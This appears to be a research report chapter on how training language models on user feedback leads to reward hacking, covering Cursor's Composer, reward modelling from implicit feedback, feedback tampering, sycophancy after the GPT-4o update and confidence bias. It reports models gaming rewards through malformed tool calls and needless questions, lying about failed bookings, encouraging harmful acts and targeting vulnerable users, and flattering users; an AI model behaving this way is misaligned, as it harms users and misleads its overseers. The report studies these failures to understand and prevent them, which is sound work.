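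They then tested two ways of learning from the logs. The first used only whether the feedback was positive or negative. KTO, a method that can learn from single answers marked good or bad, made praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. The second used what the feedback said. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each criticised answer using the user's complaint, and a smaller model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. Because GPT-4o-mini was better than most of the models in the logs, imitating its answers could improve the smaller model even if the complaints added nothing. As a control, they therefore also had GPT-4o-mini answer the same requests without seeing the complaints.

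The smaller models were Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. GPT-4 graded them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
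| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity of feedback | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten after complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on polarity helped Mistral, which started from a low level, and did little or nothing for Vicuna. Training on content beat the control on MT-Bench but did worse on WildBench, by 20 points for Mistral. With the LMSYS logs, training on content again lowered both models' WildBench scores relative to the control, and only Vicuna gained on MT-Bench. Requests that had drawn complaints were not especially useful for WildBench, since fresh answers to randomly chosen requests scored as well as or slightly better than fresh answers to those requests.

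Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow written instructions less closely. In their own example of negative feedback, a user gets a plot and then asks the model to label the y-axis. The model may have made the plot carelessly, or the user may have got exactly what they asked for and thought of the label only after seeing it. In the second case, a model that learns to anticipate the follow-up learns to add things nobody requested.

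The paper calls such feedback noisy, a term that covers several problems. GPT-4o-mini misses some feedback, users want different things, and a remark may be about an earlier answer. Random errors like these matter less as the data grow. But praise for a successful jailbreak pushes training in a consistent direction, and so do follow-ups that add a new requirement. A larger log would contain proportionally more of both, so the extra data would not average them out.

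### How Cursor trains Composer on live use

Programmers give feedback on an edit through what they say and through whether they keep, change or discard it. The company Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer, which reads files, runs commands and changes code for the user. Most of Composer's reinforcement learning happens in simulation. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model works through coding tasks in a close copy of the product, and its reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well made. But a simulation reproduces the computer more accurately than the user, so Cursor also trains on real sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this training.

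Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and records what they do. It turns billions of tokens of interaction into rewards, updates the model, checks for regressions on its own benchmarks and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say this reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

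In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor published them without sample sizes or margins of error. The measures are also much the same kind of signal that the training rewarded. An edit can stay in place because it is correct or because the user has not yet noticed a bug, and Jackson and colleagues say feedback usually arrives within an hour.

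Live training does remove one weakness of P[Love], which had to predict from old logs how users would react to more farewells. Composer is trained on users' reactions to its current policy, so the training estimates a reply's effect on the reaction, and a trick that annoys users will lower the reward in the next cycle. But it doesn't measure the reply's effect on the outcome. If an action prevents a complaint without solving the problem, live training will correctly measure the effect on complaints and reinforce the action.

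### Broken tool calls and needless questions

This happened at Cursor in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the structured text that Cursor's model Composer writes to have the editor read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with malformed calls from training, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer then learned to issue a malformed call on tasks where it was likely to fail.

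Training can make broken calls more likely without rewarding them. Suppose each failed attempt lowers the probability of similar attempts, but broken calls are discarded and have no effect on the update. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, so their probability falls. Because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to one, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

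In the second failure, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, no matter how many questions Composer had already asked. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

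An absence of complaints looks like a reasonable target because it normally follows from good work, but it also follows from doing no work. Suppose Composer receives 600 easy requests, on which 95% of its edits are right, and 400 hard ones, on which 40% are. Users complain about 80% of the bad edits and none of the good ones. If Composer attempts everything, it completes 730 requests and draws 216 complaints. If it answers every hard request with a question and the user gives up quietly, it completes only 570 requests but draws just 24 complaints.

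| | Attempts everything | Asks questions on hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed | 730 | 570 |
| Complaints | 216 | 24 |
| Share of edits that are right | 73% | 95% |

Both signals, the absence of complaints and the share of edits that users keep, improve a great deal while users get less done. In logs from a Composer that attempts everything, silence is good evidence of success, since 730 of the 784 requests without a complaint (93%) succeeded. Silence becomes weaker evidence once the policy has another way to avoid complaints. The share of edits that users keep has the same defect as hearts per message, because a policy can raise it by making fewer edits. The share of all requests that were completed would show that users are getting less done.

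Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also harder for a model to get away with. Real users want to get things done, so each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition gives a better model. That is true, but in both of their failures the reward did not capture what users want. Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, a figure outside the reward. Cursor does this kind of monitoring in simulated training too. There it noticed Composer leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and it adds new rewards when it sees such habits.

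Users can report only the hacks that bother them. Someone who wanted a feature and got three questions will probably notice, but a user who accepts a faulty edit that looks plausible won't notice, at least within the hour. A policy that talks users into being content would draw even fewer reports.

### Modelling who reacts

Cursor's training treated silence as acceptable. When the signal is a positive action, such as copying an answer, it is easy to wrongly treat every answer that nobody copied as bad. Most satisfied users do nothing, and those who act are not a random sample. Two papers from 2026 try to correct for this.

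Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the product of two hidden yes-or-no variables:

copy = preference × action.

Preference is 1 if the user likes the answer, and action is 1 if the user is disposed to react. A copy requires both. An answer without a copy belongs to one of three groups: the user liked it but was passive, disliked it and would have acted on a good one, or disliked it and was passive anyway. Let p be the probability that the user likes the answer and t the probability that they are disposed to act. Then

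P(liked | no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

The lack of a reaction counts heavily against an answer only where people normally react. For an answer with p = 0.8, the lack of a copy lowers the probability that the user liked it to 29% if it answers a factual question of a kind that people usually copy (t = 0.9), but only to 78% if it belongs to a casual chat (t = 0.1). The method, called ImplicitRM, trains one estimator for p and another for t. It repeatedly computes the group probabilities from their current values, then refits both estimators using those probabilities as labels.

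Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are the true ones. That condition is hard to meet, because only the product of p and t can be estimated from the logs. An answer that 80% of users like and 10% are disposed to copy gets copied 8% of the time, and so does one that 10% like and 80% are disposed to copy. The two variables play the same role in the equations, so swapping their estimators would fit the logs equally well. Determining which estimator represents preference therefore requires something beyond the copy data.

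The method still worked well in tests. The researchers took three public data sets with known ratings and simulated which good answers would get a reaction. They measured R², the share of the variation in true preference that a reward model's scores explain.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence treated as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best earlier method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
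| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Earlier techniques already provided most of ImplicitRM's improvement over the naive method. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against ImplicitRM scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 0.84 for one trained against the naive reward model.

These tests were easier than learning from real logs in two respects. The simulated chance of reacting depended on the true preference, whereas real users' reactions also depend on the topic, their habits and whether they are leaving. And the lowest reaction rate tested was 10% of good answers. Users of Meta AI put hearts on about 0.1% of messages, so even if they liked only half of the messages, they would have given hearts to about 0.2% of the ones they liked.

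ImplicitRM also assumes that a copy always means the user liked the answer. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, drops that assumption and models mistaken reactions explicitly, with a loss designed to give the same result as training on error-free labels. People react most when they feel strongly, and to correct for this, *CausalRM* weights the training examples using the propensity score, the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response. The paper reports gains of 32.7% on HarmBench and 49.2% on WildGuardMix, both safety tests.

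### Why reweighting leaves the reversed dependency

The usual form of propensity weighting counts each reaction 1/t times, so if one user in five reacts to some kind of answer, each reaction counts five times. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, 300 of the 350 where users gave thanks were successes, as were 200 of the other 650. Suppose that the developers learn the outcome only when the user fills in a rating, and that every rating is accurate. Users who gave thanks fill in a rating 20% of the time, and the others 4% of the time.

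| | With thanks | Without thanks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings received | 70 | 26 | 96 |
| Of these, successes | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Success rate among ratings | 86% | 31% | 71% |
| Weight per rating | 5 | 25 | – |
| Successes after weighting | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Success rate after weighting | 86% | 31% | 50% |

The raw ratings give an estimated success rate of 71%. Weighting corrects this to 50%, which is useful for measuring how well the chatbot works. But weighting doesn't change the success rates for conversations with and without thanks, so a reward model that reads the thanks learns the same scores as before, and a policy can still exploit those scores.

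Weighting cannot change this, because it is meant to recover the data developers would have if everyone reacted. In the original version of the example, they had that data, and the dependency was already reversed. The propensity score describes how likely a user is to report the outcome, not what would happen to the outcome if the policy produced the thanks.

Modelling the decision to react can help when an association comes partly from who chooses to react and when, as the one between farewells and hearts may. If a model like ImplicitRM could attribute that part to users' disposition to act, its estimate of preference would reward farewells less. But users who got what they needed may also be more likely to say goodbye, and that link between satisfaction and farewells would remain even if every user rated every message.

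## When the policy learns to produce approval itself

Even if every user rated every message, a thumbs-up would still be a downstream signal, and a reply can bring it about in two ways:

1. reply → real benefit → thumbs-up
2. reply → user's beliefs or mood → thumbs-up

A chatbot takes the first path when it pleases a user by booking a flight, and the second when it pleases them with flattery or a false claim that it booked the flight. Meta's chatbot wrote a sign of success into its own messages, whereas a policy that takes the second path influences the person who supplies the label.

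### Why an accurate reward model leaves the second path open

Suppose a chatbot tries to make a booking and fails. If it admits this, 10% of users give a thumbs-up. If it claims that the booking went through, 80% do, because they can't yet tell that it didn't. A reward model that accurately predicts thumbs-up then scores the honest reply at 0.1 and the lie at 0.8. More ratings would confirm these numbers, and so would a randomized experiment, because the lie does cause more thumbs-up.

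*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse the problem. These graphs connect an agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward.

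In one diagram by Everitt and colleagues, users give feedback while the agent is acting, and a reward model learns from that feedback. One path runs from the agent's action through the state of the world to the reward. Another runs from the action through the users' feedback to the reward model's settings, which determine how it scores the world. They use the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's improper influence on this feedback.

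In their example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area but doesn't know which of them the user wants. It can ask an expert, who answers correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything, and the reward model treats either answer as correct. Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and the user is equally likely to want or not want each. An agent that asks the expert moves only what the user wants, so on average it earns one point and delivers one point of real value. An agent that asks the fool moves both and earns two points, but on average it delivers no real value. The reward model reproduces the feedback perfectly in both cases.

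Freezing the reward model before policy training stops the policy from changing the reward model's parameters. But if the people who supplied its training data rewarded false reassurance, the frozen model will reward it too.

A diagram can't show that an agent will use the second path. Everitt and colleagues point out that a path shows only that an incentive is possible, although a missing path does rule one out. Ward, Everitt and colleagues add in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that the path exists even in a single exchange, because people have to read a reply before they can judge it.

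### What policies learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether chatbots would find and use the second path. They built four kinds of conversation, with 28 variants and about 128,000 different openings.

| Environment | Situation | What tends to win approval | What the policy learned |
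|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Support for the temptation | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking-assistance | A booking tool fails where the user can't see it | No mention of an error | To lie about the booking, or steer the user away from it |
| Action-advice | The user hesitates over a risky step | The good experience that follows the step | To play down the drawbacks so that the user takes it |
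| Political-questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

A language model played the users and rated each conversation on a 1-to-10 scale from their point of view. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the policy on these with KTO, then collected new conversations from the updated policy and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The policy learned directly from the simulated users' ratings, without a reward model trained to predict them, so a reward model's errors can't explain its behaviour.

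The policy began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one published example, a pharmacist with a gambling habit is thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained policy calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. Three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce much more harm than training on one or two turns.

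### Targeting the vulnerable 2%

In these runs, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. That is plausible for the bookings, since users cannot see the tool fail, but many people in therapy would value an unwelcome truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users had background notes suggesting they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The other users had notes suggesting they were independent, and they did not reward such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the rest properly.

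A simple calculation explains why a sensible majority gives so little protection. Let q be the probability that a user is vulnerable, given everything the policy can see. A harmful reply raises the expected rating if

q × gain > (1 − q) × loss,

where the gain is the extra rating from a vulnerable user and the loss is what the reply costs with anyone else. If the two are equal, q has to exceed 50%. Without any cues, q is 2% for everyone and the harmful reply doesn't pay. With informative notes, q is close to 1 for some users and close to 0 for the others, so the policy can exploit the first group without losing approval from the second.

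The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The policy learned to target the users who liked red, and learned this faster than it had from notes about character. In another version, the openings were identical and the policy could tell users apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

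The researchers also had a trained policy write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes described misleading the user for the user's own good. This is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces a reply, and because the prompt repeatedly instructed the policy to explain its motives.

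### What safety training and judges prevented

Mixing standard safety data into each round did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the mix. It did improve scores on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought it had worked. But the tests had often failed to detect the harmful training in the first place. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained policy scored no differently from the original model, probably because the tests lacked the cues that triggered its behaviour.

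The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. Ward and colleagues consider a similar arrangement, in which a helper advises the person giving feedback, and give a reason to expect only partial success. The policy's behaviour can still affect the feedback by changing the person's preferences, and the policy gains a further incentive to deceive the helper.

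The judge often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions Williams and colleagues tried worked best in every case. In the booking conversations, the judge stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The policy then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge missed much of this, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deception.

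In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. Such a filter limits how bad each training example can be, but the approval in the remaining examples can still push the policy toward harmful behaviour.

The simulated users limit what we can conclude from these results. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took the risky step in action-advice then had a good experience. The researchers wrote the prompts that made some users reward harmful encouragement, so we can't tell from the experiments how many real people would do so. In most environments, the rater was the same model that the policy started from, and the policy may find wording that this rater scores highly but a person would not. Williams and colleagues present their work as evidence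 that targeted manipulation can emerge, not as an estimate of how common it is.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used feedback from real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI explained the episode briefly the following week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the second post, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

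The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, though it does not report lowering the weight of any existing reward.

That could happen without anyone altering the primary signal, because a modest new reward can outweigh a penalty that had seemed large enough to deter flattery. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering reply and user ratings add two before weighting. Flattery then lowers the total reward by 0.2 if the ratings have a weight of 0.4, but raises it by 0.2 if the weight is 0.6.

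Tests before the release didn't stop it. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small share of users who were given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI usually judges such tests by thumbs ratings, preferences between two replies, and usage patterns. These measures overlap with the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

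By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI had direct evidence of the new reward, the test results and the model's behaviour after release, but its explanation of the cause is much less certain. It calls the explanation an early assessment, and says each change may have played a part and user feedback likely amplified the shift. It doesn't report in either post that it trained the same update without the thumbs reward, which would have been the obvious check. The episode fits the second path to a thumbs-up, but without that comparison it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from user ratings.

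In the first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help when users eventually discover the truth, as someone with a false flight booking will at the airport. It would help less with flattery, since a user who enjoys it may stay satisfied for months.

The second post is mostly about how OpenAI approves releases. OpenAI said it would treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It had also promised to refine its training to discourage sycophancy and to give users more control over the model's personality. It did not say it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

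The company noticed this problem within days, partly because the change was visible. A policy that misled only a small group would be harder to catch, and it might learn to do so even from rare feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If 2% of them were vulnerable, each sent one message a week, and they rated messages as rarely as Meta AI's users gave hearts, the company would receive about 10,000 ratings a week from vulnerable users.

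### Studies that find a weak link with flattery

Flattery may have sources other than approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier evidence was mixed. One team found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later check of OpenAI's models of this kind did not.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy after each training stage of three open models with three to eight billion parameters. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then went through preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper's three benchmarks measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it shares the user's stated opinion, and how often it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table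 gives the change in each score during preference training, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Shares the user's opinion | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Protects the user's self-image | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. Models were already about that sycophantic after learning to imitate example answers. The largest later rise was 11.7 points in how often OLMo 3 shared the user's opinion, and it came from a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

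These results count against the view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They are less informative about live user feedback, because the preference training used fixed sets of comparisons and didn't repeatedly collect reactions to the current policy. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that other companies' models wrote much of the imitation data. Those models had been through preference training, so some of the flattery may have come indirectly from human approval. In all three families, the preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones, which suggests that the comparisons favour sycophancy somewhat.

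*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) graded answers in three sets of human comparisons by how far they validated the user's claims. The set closest to ordinary user feedback came from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. The preferred answer was more validating in 28.4% of pairs, less validating in 19.8%, and equally validating in the rest. The gap was slightly larger in a set from paid crowdworkers and only 1.5 percentage points in a set designed to capture diverse values.

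Some of this preference is reasonable, since validating a correct claim is helpful. But in Chatbot Arena the gap was larger for invalid moral or interpersonal claims (23.4 points) than for valid factual ones (14.2 points). In the set designed for diverse values, the gap for those invalid claims was small and reversed, at −2.3 points. How developers recruit and instruct raters may therefore matter as much as whether they use human feedback.

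Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these labels, but policy training can turn a small preference into a large change. Leaving out ties, the more validating answer wins 59% of the votes in Chatbot Arena, a Bradley-Terry lead of 0.36 points. If a reward model gave that bonus to validation regardless of content, the optimal policy with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more validating answer by about 37. Two answers that began equally likely would end up at 97% and 3%. Real training doesn't usually reach this optimum, and other qualities of the answers may explain part of the lead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers that the starting policy produces.

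Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that inappropriate agreement can increase without further training. When they put a short profile of the user directly before a question, it rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. This is relevant to GPT-4o because the April update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI said that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

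Meta's experiment with hearts came closer to a direct test of user feedback, but the team did not measure whether the policies agreed with more false claims.

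## Confident tone as a stand-in for being right

A reply can also win approval by sounding certain. Someone who knows the answer tends to get it right and state it without hesitation, so confident answers are right more often than hedged ones. A reward model that has trouble checking facts can use tone to predict which answers are good. A policy trained on its score can then raise that score by sounding more confident, without knowing anything more.

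### A shared cause

The causal arrows differ from those in the case of a user's thanks:

correct answer ← knowledge → confident tone

Knowledge tends to produce both correct answers and a confident tone, but the tone does not depend on the answer being correct. A student who knows the method but slips in the last line of a sum will be just as confident about the wrong total. Whether a user says thanks can reveal such a slip, because the user has tried the answer by then. Relying on confidence is therefore not strictly a reversed dependency, but it fails in the same way when a policy sets the tone deliberately.

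In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine language models from 2023, mostly with prompts that asked for some expression of certainty. Answers with a confident phrase were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Confident phrases appeared in 20% of the answers and hedges in 14%. If a reward model learns these two success rates and a policy then replaces every hedge with a confident phrase, the predicted success rate for the answers with either kind of phrase rises from 44% to 53%, but still only 44% of them are right.

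Whether better reward models would solve the problem depends partly on which of the two causal structures applies. If the diagram is right, tone adds no information about correctness for anyone who can assess the knowledge behind an answer or check the answer itself. A more capable reward model could therefore rely less on tone, provided its labels reflect correctness and not the raters' taste in tone. A downstream signal is harder to do without, because it also reflects causes of success that nobody recorded.

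How confident people sound also depends on more than what they know. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews linguistic research on why people strengthen or soften their claims. Speakers may sound more certain to persuade, and they may hedge out of politeness, especially with a manager or teacher. This makes tone a less reliable sign of what someone knows, even before a policy starts to exploit it.

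### Confidence scores before and after RLHF

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared two models before and after training on human preferences. The Llama 3 model was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the Tulu 2 model with DPO, which adjusts the policy directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the models' ratings varied widely before this training and were mostly high afterward. They found the same shift on five other sets of questions.

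One experiment tested whether reward models favour answers with high confidence ratings. It used pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test in which one answer of each pair is known to be better, and appended a random confidence score to each answer. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. A prompt asking for a confidence rating explained the scale. The experiment covered ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, and the Tulu 2 DPO model, whose probabilities can serve as a reward score.

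| Test | Answers compared | What the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | Better against worse | Mostly the better answer |
| Reversed confidence | Better with a low score against worse with a high score | The worse answer far more often than before |
| Better answer twice | High score against low score | High score |
| Worse answer twice | High score against low score | High score |

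The last test gives the clearest evidence of a fault. A reward model that tracked quality should favour high confidence on a good answer and low confidence on a bad one. Both versions contain the same answer, so only the confidence score can explain the model's preference between them.

However, an appended confidence score differs from a confident tone, and such scores rarely appear in reward models' training data. When Leng and colleagues removed the prompt that explained the scale, the preference for high scores remained but was smaller, so the prompt accounts for part of it. The worse answer in a RewardBench pair may also be factually correct and rejected for another reason, in which case high confidence would be appropriate.

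Higher confidence also doesn't always mean worse calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The usual measure, calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share that are right. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but in their results for Llama 3, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. The model became more accurate, so more of its confidence was justified. With step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 44 points to 26. Both before and after PPO, the error was close to the model's share of wrong answers, as it would be for a model that always gives a confidence rating of 10.

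### Whether reward models copy their raters

Reward models may favour confidence because the people they learned from do. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators judged generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors. The paper calls assertiveness a confounder, but in this report's terms it is a cause of the label. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that RLHF disproportionately increases assertiveness.

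Zhou and colleagues searched preference data for the origin of overconfidence and found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty but did not favour added phrases of certainty. A reward model they tested also gave its highest scores to plain statements. Raters may therefore reward the absence of doubt more than any display of confidence.

This preference can be reasonable for a rater who can't check the answers. If confident answers are right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, a rater who chooses the confident answer will be right more often. Both the rater and the reward model use tone as evidence of correctness, and that evidence loses its value once a policy controls the tone. A reward model that copied such raters perfectly would have the same weakness.

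RewardBench results can't show whether reward models exaggerate raters' preference for confident wording. A reward model that always scores confident wording a tenth of a point higher will rank it first every time, even though under the Bradley-Terry formula that lead means only 52% of raters are expected to prefer it. Finding out would require showing raters the same pairs and comparing their votes with the gaps between scores.

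### Two repairs for the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two ways to make high confidence pay only when an answer is good. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on four variants of each pair: the preferred answer with high and low confidence, and the rejected answer with high and low confidence. The loss is

−log σ(r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

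The first term is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer higher with high confidence than with low, and the second is small when it does the opposite for the rejected answer. Always rewarding high confidence lowers the first term but raises the second. Both terms are small only if the way the model scores confidence depends on the quality of the answer. Neither term compares the preferred answer with the rejected one, so Leng and colleagues apply the loss to a reward model that can already rank answers. After retraining, the model gave rejected answers higher scores when their confidence was low, and it ranked the original pairs about as well as before.

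The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during policy training:

adjusted reward = r + w(r − m)(s − 0.5).

Here r is the score of the answer with its confidence statement deleted, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and m is a running mean of recent scores. After each batch of answers, m moves a tenth of the way towards that batch's average. Leng and colleagues set w to 2.

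Suppose the mean reward m is 1 and an answer scores 2. With a stated confidence of 0.9, the adjusted reward is 2 + 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 2.8. With a confidence of 0.1, it is 1.2. For an answer that scores 0, the adjusted rewards are −0.8 and 0.8. Higher confidence now raises the reward of an above-average answer and lowers that of a below-average one. The mean has to be updated as the policy improves, since otherwise all the policy's answers would eventually score above it and higher confidence would always raise the reward. When Leng and colleagues froze m at its initial value, calibration was consistently worse.

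With w at 2, the formula simplifies to m + 2s(r − m), so confidence works like a stake in a bet. Suppose the policy's answer has a 60% chance of scoring 2 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, with m still at 1. The expected score is 1.2 and the expected adjusted reward is 1 + 0.4s, so the policy does best by claiming complete certainty (s = 1), despite having only a 60% chance of a good answer. If the expected score were below 1, its best choice would be zero confidence, and its reward would then be m no matter how bad the answer was. This may partly explain why raising w from 0.5 to 2 lowered the policy's MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.87.

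In the headline result, PPO-M lowered Llama 3 8B's calibration error on GSM8K by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73, compared with PPO on the same prompts with the unrepaired reward model. Because a more accurate model has a smaller error even if its confidence stays the same, the gain in accuracy accounts for 2.73 of the 6.44 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average stated confidence fell only from 99.8% to about 96%. Its confidence also remained nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55, where chance is 0.5. When the same policy had to answer without showing its working, it got 12% of the problems right and had a calibration error of 84 points.

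PPO-C did better on the multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where direct answers had a calibration error of 4.6 points, compared with 17.3 after ordinary PPO. But the AUROC barely changed (0.58 in both cases), which suggests the policy mostly lowered its overall confidence. That still helps users who read the stated confidence, though it helps them less in deciding which answers to check.

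Both repairs also rely on the raters' judgement. If raters preferred a confident but false answer, PPO-M treats it as good and trains the reward model to favour high confidence in it. PPO-C deletes the line with the confidence score, but the reward model still scores text containing phrases such as "the answer is certainly 540".

### Hedged wording in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording directly by comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions with known answers. They used five reward models. Three were from the Skywork V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 and two on different sizes of Qwen3. The Llama version led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a newer edition of the test that Leng and colleagues used. The other two were a Llama-based model from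 the research institute Allen AI and an older, weaker model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

A confident tone can be part of what makes an answer good, and their standard allows for this. They hold that a reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. Hedging should lower the score of a correct answer, since it makes the user doubt a true statement, but never so much that a wrong answer scores higher.

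Adding a hedge to the correct answer made reward models choose it over a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice maths problems, the leading Skywork model ranked the hedged correct answer above a direct wrong answer only 26.5% of the time. All the models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

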